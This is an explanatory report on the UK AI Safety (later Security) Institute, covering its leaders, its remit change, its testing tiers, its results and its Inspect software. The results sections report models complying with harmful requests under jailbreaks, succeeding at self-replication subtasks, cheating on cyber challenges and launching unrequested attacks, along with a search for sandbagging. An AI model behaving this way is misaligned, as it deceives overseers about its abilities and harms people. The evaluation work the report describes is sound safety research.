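# Who led AI testing at the UK AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute, in 2024 and 2025

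## Who led the testing, and how the institute's remit changed

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Ministers launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. Both names shorten to AISI. Throughout 2024 and 2025 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

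The institute mainly tests frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains that staff looked for systems likely to match or exceed the current best, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a system can do or how well its safeguards hold. The institute's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stresses that an evaluation has no pass mark and sets no conditions for release.

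Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it, which the institute can do only with the developer's agreement. In November 2024, the institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

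None of the institute's progress reports names a head of testing. A chair spoke for the organisation, a director ran it, and a chief technology officer and several research directors led its scientific work. Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant, is the only person whose official biography credits him with leading the evaluation teams. He had a much lower public profile than the researchers.

### From taskforce to institute

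The institute grew out of a team that the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth became its chair that June. The department then employed only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

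Hogarth measured progress by the researchers' combined years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. This is a fair measure of recruitment, but outsiders can't tell from it who was running which work.

Several AI companies had promised the Taskforce early access to their models in June 2023. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched the institute on the summit's second day. The Taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The Taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with policy officials in DSIT.

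In February, Hogarth (2024) announced in the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that pre-deployment testing had begun. The institute then had 23 technical researchers. Ilott and Leung reported that by its first anniversary, staff had evaluated 16 models, some already public, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies taking part.

### The posts and what their holders answered for

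| Person | Post | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | From June 2023 |
| Oliver Ilott | Director | September 2023 to about August 2025 |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | By May 2024, to September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | From February 2024; since departed |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director, societal impacts | From February 2024 |
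| Yarin Gal | Research director | From September 2023; since departed |
| Nate Burnikell | Head of Safety in the Taskforce, later deputy director of the Research Unit | From 2023; chief strategy officer since August 2026 |

As chair of the Taskforce, Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. DSIT's most senior official was formally accountable for the money, and its ministers were accountable to Parliament. The progress reports show Hogarth recruiting researchers, signing up partner organisations and explaining the work to the public. They do not show Hogarth choosing or running tests.

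The founding paper said the institute would have a chief executive, but neither the February nor the May 2024 progress report mentions one, and Ilott carried on as director. He had come from Downing Street, where he led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, and before that he ran the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Hogarth described Ilott's job as leading the civil service team, so it was a management post, and an important one in an organisation trying to hire at start-up speed under Treasury spending rules.

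Leung joined in October 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) described her as the former leader of OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, with a focus on regulation and on safety protocols for future systems. Her doctoral thesis was also on AI governance, so she had made her name in policy before she became the institute's chief technology officer. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, mentions that promotion in one sentence and does not describe her duties. When she left the post two years later, ministers credited her with helping to build the institute's technical research capability and its programme of work, which suggests wide responsibility but does not connect her with any particular test.

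Hogarth seemed proudest of recruiting Geoffrey Irving. In the summer of 2023 a candidate had told Hogarth that the Taskforce might get some good people but probably nobody like Irving. Irving had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind and, before that, a team at OpenAI working on the safety of language models. He is best known for "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than people by having them argue opposing sides before a human judge. He joined as research director in February 2024 and still had that title in May. An undated page of the AI Security Institute lists him as chief scientist alongside Beaumont as interim director, so his title changed after May 2024 and before the end of Beaumont's tenure. The public record does not give a more exact date.

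There is better evidence that Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, led testing. In its published approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) stated that he would lead the societal impacts workstream "ahead of the next model evaluations", with a staff of researchers, engineers and behavioural scientists. This is the clearest case in the institute's early papers of a named person taking charge of a named set of tests. Gal led a machine learning group at Oxford and kept his university post. The progress reports call him a research director, but the early papers don't put him in charge of any particular tests.

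Two early figures left before most of the testing took place. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher on AI alignment, helped scope the research programme before the Bletchley summit and returned to academia and advocacy after about six months. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a large public red-teaming event in 2023, in which people probed models for harmful behaviour, joined that October to work on safety infrastructure and on evaluating social harms. By February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", as Hogarth put it, partly so that she could pursue other projects. Hogarth called her a research director at that point, although the October report had given her no title. Summerfield, whose arrival was announced alongside her departure, became the new leader of the societal impacts work.

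According to the UK government's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, Burnikell was Head of Safety in the Taskforce and then held several leadership posts at the institute, the last before his 2026 promotion being deputy director of the Research Unit. In that post he set the research strategy and led the teams that did the technical research and ran the evaluations. As described, this is closer to running the tests than anything the official pages attribute to Irving, Gal or Leung. But the biography gives no dates for the post, so it doesn't establish that he led those teams throughout 2024 and 2025. The official accounts also don't explain how his authority over research strategy fitted with that of a chief technology officer and a chief scientist. Burnikell plausibly managed the teams while the scientists shaped the content of the tests, but this is an inference from job titles and careers.

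The leaders of individual testing teams are even harder to identify. In February 2024 Hogarth was advertising for people to lead the teams on cyber-attacks and safeguards, two of the institute's main areas of testing. The May progress report gave headline results in both areas but did not name the people who had taken the jobs.

### What the institute tested for before the renaming

The founding paper set four subjects for the institute's evaluations. Staff would test for abilities that help people cause harm, such as skill in cyber-attacks or in biology and chemistry. They would also examine the security of AI systems and the strength of their safeguards, and look for signs that people might lose control of a system. Under societal impacts, they would study manipulation, privacy, effects on democracy, "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination. In the UK government's launch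 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers likewise promised to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

In February 2024 the institute published a test for bias, which examined whether a language model gives different career advice to teenagers from different backgrounds. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities, then varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The model played the part of a friend who had got to know the teenager over time, as some apps do, and recommended a career. The designers wanted a form of bias with a measurable cost, in this case the difference in likely earnings.

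One profile described a person who liked French and history. When the person's parents were affluent, the model recommended "diplomat" 93% of the time and "historian" 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended "diplomat" 13% of the time and "historian" 74%.

The gap is very large, but the evidence for it is thin. The institute gave detailed figures only for this profile, and did not publish the model's name or the number of runs. The study was also one of the demonstrations the Taskforce had prepared for Bletchley, and the institute cautioned that their purpose was "not to present robust evaluations research". The study does show that the institute's work included testing for bias, and that the institute chose to present this testing publicly.

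The emphasis then gradually changed. In the same February paper, the institute said its next societal studies would concentrate on AI's psychological effects and its influence on people's beliefs. *Early lessons*, published in October 2024, gave manipulation and unsafe advice, but not bias, as examples of societal impacts. By then the societal impacts team had also begun examining whether AI could enable "criminal misuse and social destabilisation". Part of the agenda that came with the institute's new name was therefore in place four months before the change.

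### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. His department explained in the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also argued that the change would help economic growth, because people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted the state to deal with its dangers.

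The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The department also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI. The partnership may not have been entirely new. The founding paper of 2023 had included plans to draw on defence expertise. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle described the institute's scientists as already collaborating closely with the laboratory on AI's dual-use scientific abilities, which serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

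What the institute lost took one sentence: it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle gave his fullest account of the change on 24 February, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) told her that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which checks AI products for safety and fairness. He argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", meaning both models anyone can download and those a company keeps on its own servers. He kept loss of control in the remit, citing the warning in that year's International AI Safety Report that risks might come from the models themselves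 as well as from people misusing them.

Early press coverage had described the announcement differently from Kyle's letter. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported for Fortune that the institute no longer watched societal risks and no longer appeared to focus on AI running out of control. In his letter, Kyle answered the point about control. On societal risks, Meyer went further than the government's text, which ruled out bias and freedom of speech but did not mention manipulation or the psychological effects of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, made a narrower criticism. He told Meyer that ministers seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority, and that it was unclear who would now deal with the harms the institute had once promised to study. Kyle's answer, in his letter to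 Onwurah, was a competition for technical fixes, which is different from having government scientists test the leading models for discrimination.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". On the day of the letter, he told MPs in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth, the chair, said the institute's focus had been on security from the start.

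That is right for most of the testing, since weapons, cyber-attacks, safeguards and autonomous AI were on the institute's list in February 2024 and stayed there. It is wrong for bias, which the founding paper and the launch press release both named, and which the institute tested for in the career-advice test. The meaning of "security" had also changed. In 2023 DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack and theft, whereas in 2025 Kyle used the word for protecting the country from people who misuse AI.

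The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, raised a separate objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had been chosen by the Taskforce in 2023 to lead its study of cyber risks with the security firm Trail of Bits. Khlaaf (2025) was concerned about the defence laboratory's involvement, not the loss of bias testing. She took that involvement as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. She argued that such systems have security weaknesses of their own and that adversaries might extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the prospect that the institute would investigate these dangers, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear the systems for military use before they were ready. She thought proper evaluation had to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

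The claim of continuity does not answer this objection, since a body can keep the same list of risks and still be too close to the companies it tests. Kyle's announcement gave her some support. The press release on the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. A different government unit negotiated that deal, and nothing in the release suggests that it affected any test. Even so, the government was seeking a partnership with a company whose models its institute evaluates.

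### Turnover since the summer of 2025

Within eight months of the renaming, two of the institute's leaders had taken on other government posts. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) announced on 15 August 2025 that Leung would divide her time between Downing Street and the institute, where she remained chief technology officer. The same month, Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI. His responsibilities still included the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

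Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director that autumn. Transformer reported the appointment in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and the institute confirmed it when asked. By then, Liz Kendall had also replaced Kyle as Technology Secretary.

In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. In August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI who had helped to set up the institute, became director. Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Leung gave up both of her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, as ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the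 AI Security Institute* (2026).

Irving and Gal have also left. The AI Security Institute's recruitment page now lists them, without dates, as "Former Chief Scientist" and "Former Research Director". The institute has also published a job advertisement, *Chief Research Officer*, for someone to shape its technical strategy and lead the organisation jointly with the director. That role carries more explicit authority over the science than any title did in 2024 or 2025. At the end of November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the Prime Minister as the institute's directors.

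It is uncertain whether Hogarth and Summerfield are still in post. The institute listed Hogarth as chair and Summerfield as research director while Beaumont was interim director, and the announcements of August and September 2026 do not mention either of them leaving or being replaced.

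## How the institute tests an AI model

The institute set out its testing method in two documents in 2024. In February, it published the risks it would test for and the techniques it would use. *Early lessons*, published in October, describes how staff prepare and run a test and what they need from the company. It covers both what the institute does and what it hopes to do, and it isn't always easy to tell which is which.

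### Choosing the models and the risks

The institute can't test every model. In February 2024, when choosing which to test, it considered how many people would be able to use a model and how much computing power was used to train it. By October, staff acknowledged that they could miss other risky systems if they concentrated on the most capable ones. For instance, a specialised biology model might need little computing power and still be dangerous.

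Staff also wanted to test the same model more than once, because it could gain new abilities after release. A company might add web search, or outside researchers might find a better way to turn the model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself.

The institute's tests cover four areas, close to those in the founding paper: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards, meaning the developer's defences against misuse. For autonomous systems, staff look at whether a model acting on its own could copy itself across the internet, deceive people or build a more capable model. The institute chose these areas because the potential harm was large and government had expertise, particularly on national security, that others lacked.

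A test score means little unless it is connected to a harm, so staff write risk models that trace how an ability such as coding could lead to, for example, an attack on critical infrastructure. They then design the test around the risk model. If they are worried about inexperienced attackers, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and staff might take them from recorded conversations with beginners. Testing directly for the ability to cause mass harm would be dangerous, so staff use safer substitute tasks and have to show that these are good substitutes. The institute wants eventually to decide before testing which results would cross a danger threshold, but in October 2024 it had only begun that work.

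### The four techniques

Automated question sets are the quickest technique. Staff put hundreds of questions to a model, and another model usually marks the answers against a guide written by experts. This tests a wide range of topics with few resources, but it doesn't resemble the way people use AI. The institute uses the scores to decide what to examine more closely and warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

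For agent tasks, staff connect the model to software tools and give it a goal that takes many steps. Many of these tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden string of text. Success is easy to check, and the tasks measure whether a model can carry out actions as well as answer questions. But a puzzle with one solution is not much like a real attack, and the institute had not decided how far to move towards larger, more open-ended tasks.

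In expert red teaming, specialists test the model themselves. They may work through the steps of a particular crime, or set a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This gives much more detail about what a model can do, but it takes a lot of expert time, so it covers fewer subjects and staff usually try each scenario only once.

Human uplift studies most directly test what governments want to know, which is whether AI makes people better at a harmful task than they would be with existing tools such as web search. Researchers compare the results of a group that uses the model with those of a group that doesn't. In the early cyber study with Trail of Bits, experts judged how well models handled each stage of an attack, but no group attempted the same stages without AI, so the study could not measure how much the models helped. Uplift studies are slow and need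 harmless versions of harmful tasks, which makes them impractical for most subjects. But staff can use the results to decide what level of ability to worry about, then check for it with cheaper automated tests.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company offers the institute a new model a few weeks before launch, and the main concern is cyber-attacks.

Most of the preparation happens before the model arrives. Staff write down the risk model, the tasks, the human or AI scores they will compare against, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim they expect to make, and they draft the report. The institute's research directors and outside advisers review these plans. This review is the directors' clearest role in the published method. The institute likens the planning to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before seeing the data. Planning early saves time when a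 launch is close and makes it harder to decide afterwards which results matter. The plan leaves out the final prompts because staff can write those only once they have the model.

For security, the company and the exercise then get separate code names. Only people on a named list can see the sensitive material, which includes the company's trade secrets and any methods staff find for drawing out dangerous abilities.

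Once staff have access to a model, they try to draw out everything it can do, a process called elicitation. They try different prompts and settings, add software tools, train the model further if the company allows it, and look for ways past its safeguards. They tune the set-up on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the results.

Mistakes in the set-up can also lower scores. The American and British institutes described this problem in their joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). After running all the cyber tasks, the British staff found that one of the model's tools kept timing out and that the prompt did not give the target computer's name. Scores rose when they fixed these faults.

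*Early lessons* sets out three tiers of testing, each more demanding than the last.

| Tier | Work | Time | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | Starting point |
| 2: standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | Signs in Tier 1 of a relevant gain over the best earlier models |
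| 3: elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes a human uplift study | Several weeks | A significant jump in ability, or worrying findings in Tier 2 |

In the imagined test, the model solves more hacking challenges than any earlier one, so staff move to Tier 2. They read its attempts and give it hints to find out how much human help it needs. In the Claude test, one task required exploiting three weaknesses. The model consistently found two, but even with extra hints it showed no sign of managing the core of the task, an attack on the system's cryptography. If a few hints had been enough, a person with modest skills might have been able to finish the task with the model's help, and staff would have had reason to go on to Tier 3.

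The weak point of this design is the first step, because a reassuring Tier 1 score can end the inquiry even though Tier 1 is the least accurate tier. The institute listed such false negatives as an open scientific question. Another difficulty is that going through all three tiers in turn would probably take more than a month. The institute considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model and then checking how well the results carried over. It also called the tiers an "ideal end state", so tests in 2024 may not all have followed them.

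Finally, staff report their findings to the developer, ideally before launch, so that the company can fix its safeguards. The US and UK institutes did this for Claude, according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

### The access the institute asks for

In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute listed what it needs from companies to do this well:

- **A "helpful only" version of the model**, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for release. If a model refuses to answer, staff can't tell what it knows.
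- **Control over the safeguards**, so that staff can switch them on and off and see how much difference they make.
- **Fine-tuning access**, which lets staff train the model further on a particular subject and get closer to its full ability.
- **Regular talks with the company's own testers**, including their results, which staff can compare with their own.
- **Enough time** to test, check the findings and report back before launch.
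- **A promise not to log the tests**, because a company that kept the questions could learn how the institute tests.

Companies have not always provided all this. The institute acknowledged in December 2025 that it often lacked fine-tuning access. In June 2024 Anthropic disclosed that the institute had tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but how much access it had is less certain. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) argued that the access must have been shallow, since Anthropic would otherwise have advertised it. That is a guess based on what Anthropic did not say, but the post was right that testers with limited access could miss abilities that users later find.

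### Results from 2023 and 2024

For the institute's earliest published trend, its researchers asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. The result shows how fast the models were gaining knowledge, but not whether that knowledge helped anyone do more in a laboratory.

In May 2024, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (AISI, 2024) presented the institute's first broad set of results. It covered five models already in public use, identified only by colours. Staff asked the models more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology. Human experts, most with PhDs, answered some of the same questions, with web search and up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts.

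The models were much weaker at hacking. The best solved over half of 83 challenges written for high-school students but made little progress on 12 written for university students. Scores were similar on ten challenges that staff wrote privately, so the models had probably not just memorised published solutions. Working as agents, two models completed between 20% and 40% of tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and no model completed a longer one. The safeguards did worst. Under simple attacks, all four models in the published safeguard results complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five tries.

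For the joint tests with the American institute at the end of the year, each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings. The British cyber tests of the upgraded Claude used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which experts had graded by the skill a person would need. A challenge counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. Claude solved 90% of the challenges suited to a technical person with no security training, up from 82% for the previous version. It solved 36% of those suited to an apprentice with one to three years' experience, up from 29%, a difference of one challenge out of 14.

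To test the safeguards, staff reused, unchanged, an attack they had built for the model's previous version. The new model complied with 78% of the requests they took from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, on the first attempt and 98% within five. Its accuracy on a difficult science quiz stayed at about 60% under the attack, which suggests that breaking the safeguards did not make the model less capable. The British institute withheld its biology findings.

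A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, showed how much a score can depend on the set-up. Staff received an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so they adapted their software and reran the tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 scored 79% on the easier cyber challenges, against Claude's 90%, and 50% on software engineering tasks, against Claude's 67%. Their report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results, and does not explain the difference. The British staff said they did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

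The institute publishes scores for only part of its testing. Ilott and Leung said that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and that many results were too sensitive to release.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows trends across two years of results but doesn't name the models, so readers can't check how a particular company's models performed.

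On apprentice-level cyber tasks, the best models' average success rate over repeated attempts rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. In the joint tests, a model needed to succeed only once in ten attempts, so comparing Claude's 36% with the later 50% would understate the progress. In 2025 staff also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, the kind that usually requires ten years' experience.

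Elicitation made a difference here too. Staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, and its success rate on their practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Earlier scores may well have been too low for lack of similar work.

The institute later reported on human uplift in biology. People without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with AI and some with only the internet. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is stronger evidence than any question set because it compares people with and without the technology, but it covers only writing instructions. The institute reported separately that novices using AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gave no figures.

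Safeguards improved in some areas. Staff compared two models released six months apart, looking for a single method that would get each model to answer many requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to do this with the first model, using a known weakness, and more than seven hours with the second, which required a new attack. Protection was weaker for other subjects, and staff found such a method for every system they tested.

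To study loss of control, the institute tested models on 11 simplified tasks that a model would need to complete to copy itself across the internet. The success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models in the summer of 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at later installing a copy and keeping it running. Staff also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model had planned to underperform, and found none. The search would have missed a model that deliberately underperformed without writing down its reasoning.

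The institute continued to study societal impacts after its name changed, although Meyer had reported that it had stopped. It found that larger models were more persuasive in political conversations, and that training a model to persuade had a greater effect than model size. But in an experiment on learning about political issues, people who used a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet. In a separate survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

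### The latest cyber results

The cyber scores of 2024 and 2025 are out of date. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these challenges a year earlier.

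Staff had also built a harder test, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which staff estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing before reaching the industrial part.

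These networks are easier targets than many real ones because nobody defends them and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once someone had given it initial access, but could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Within weeks, a newer version of the model completed the simulated attack on the remaining network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported the institute's May results, in which this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks.

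The institute measures how long a cyber task would take a human expert and tracks the longest tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), they pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe.

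In *Updates on AISI's work*, AISI reported in 2026 that recent models that anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The small gap matters for safeguards because anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

In July the institute found that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined had tried to get round the rules of its cyber challenges, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that captures a flag may therefore have found a shortcut and may lack the skill the challenge was meant to measure.

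Staff have since begun testing whether models launch attacks that nobody asked for. In September 2026 they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models, by tampering with software that other people rely on.

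## Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software

The institute's staff write and run their tests in Inspect, a software library that anyone can use and change for free. Ministers announced its release on 10 May 2024 in the UK government press release *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). The institute's blog post about the release is dated 21 April, but the press release described the software as available from 10 May.

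### Why a government body wrote its own software

To test AI models, a team needs software that connects to each company's models, runs the models' commands safely, marks thousands of answers and keeps records. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, most teams built all this from scratch and rarely documented it. In November 2024, Allaire complained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the result was duplicated work that nobody outside each organisation reviewed.

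Hogarth argued that AI needed coordination across borders and institutions, and that open source could help governments, companies, academics and civil society achieve it. For joint safety testing, he wanted "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". He also presented the release as a way of giving back to open-source AI projects that had published their own code and training data. The institute could not require anyone to adopt its methods, so giving away the software was one of its few ways to spread them.

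JJ Allaire, a member of the institute's technical staff in 2024, created Inspect. Allaire said the aim was to give governments, researchers and AI companies a technical foundation for working together. By June 2026 Allaire was at Meridian Labs, which makes many of Inspect's add-ons, including tools for reading test records and drawing charts. More than 50 people had contributed code to Inspect by November 2024, and more than 240 by June 2026.

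### An evaluation, step by step

An Inspect evaluation starts with a dataset, usually a table with a question or task in one column and the target answer, or guidance for marking, in another. The example on the home page of UK AISI's *Inspect* tests whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, and the model has to work out where Hannah will look for it. The target answer is "pantry".

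The solver puts the question to the model. The simplest solver sends the prompt and collects the answer. The one in the sweater example first prompts the model to reason step by step, then collects an answer and has the model criticise its own work. For an agent test, the solver also gives the model its tools, such as a command line. Testers can also give the same task to a person to get a human score for comparison.

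For safety, Inspect runs an agent's commands in an isolated environment, or sandbox. This is usually a Docker container, which separates programs from the rest of the computer. Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox, passes in each command that the model requests, and returns the output. Each task gets its own sandbox, so that one attempt can't interfere with another. For a hacking test, staff can set up several connected machines and hide the flag on the one the model has to attack.

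Inspect's default container has no network access. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that a team that supplies its own configuration loses this protection unless it adds the setting back. The block also doesn't cover tools that run outside the container, such as web search. A capable model may gain full control inside its container, so for high-risk tests the institute offers virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer and isolate the model more strongly.

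Next, the scorer compares the model's output with the target. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists simple methods that look for an exact match, a number or a multiple-choice letter. These methods use little compute and are consistent, but they are crude. If the right answer is the pantry, a scorer that accepts the target anywhere in the output would give credit for "not the pantry". A stricter scorer can fail a correct answer because of its format. For open-ended questions, a second model marks the answers.

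Inspect saves a log, which for an agent contains the instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, and its tool calls and their results. The institute's staff increasingly study these logs alongside the scores, since an agent may have failed a task because of a broken tool or passed it by taking a shortcut. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains the practice. Testers can also rescore a saved log with a different scorer without running the model again.

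### Checking the automatic marker

Experts can't mark every answer to the institute's open-ended questions, which usually run to 100 to 400 words each. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how staff use a model to do the marking. Experts write guidance on what makes an answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. The marking model must treat that guidance as complete and use no outside knowledge, but it may accept synonyms. It gives refusals a separate grade so that staff don't mistake them for an inability to answer.

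Staff check the marker again when a new system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family of models. Experts typically grade 50 of the new system's answers for each set of questions, and staff compare their grades with the marker's. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The institute's finished question sets usually reach 0.75 to 0.90, which means 10% to 25% as much disagreement as chance would produce.

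A marker can agree with experts most of the time and still favour one model. To check for this, staff compare the share of answers the marker grades as correct with the share experts grade as correct, for both human and AI answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had found no sign that marking models preferred their own answers. But 50 answers is a small sample. If the marker and the expert disagree on five of them, and each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, all five will go the same way about one time in 16, making a fair marker look ten percentage points too generous or too harsh.

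Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed a fuller check at the institute in *Skewed Score*. Their statistical model accounts for who marked each answer, how long it was and which AI model wrote it, so researchers can separate, for example, a marker's preference for long answers from a real difference in quality.

Outside research supports both written guidance and checks. RAND tested automatic markers on essays, biology questions and harmful requests, and found that marking against a single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with its baseline markers. The best marker did about as well as a small group of non-experts, a lower standard than the specialists the institute uses. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a paper on software for testing such markers, notes that researchers rarely measure a marker's reliability systematically or report it with their results.

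### How far chance can move a score

Even with perfect marking, a model's score depends partly on which questions the testers happened to choose. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), of Anthropic, recommends treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and reporting a standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary between samples. Miller found that Inspect's built-in function calculates the standard error correctly.

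Take an invented example in which a model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 52% to 72%. If a second model scores 66% and the two results are treated as separate, the four-point gap has a standard error of 6.8 points, because both scores are uncertain. That gap is too small for the test to show which model is better.

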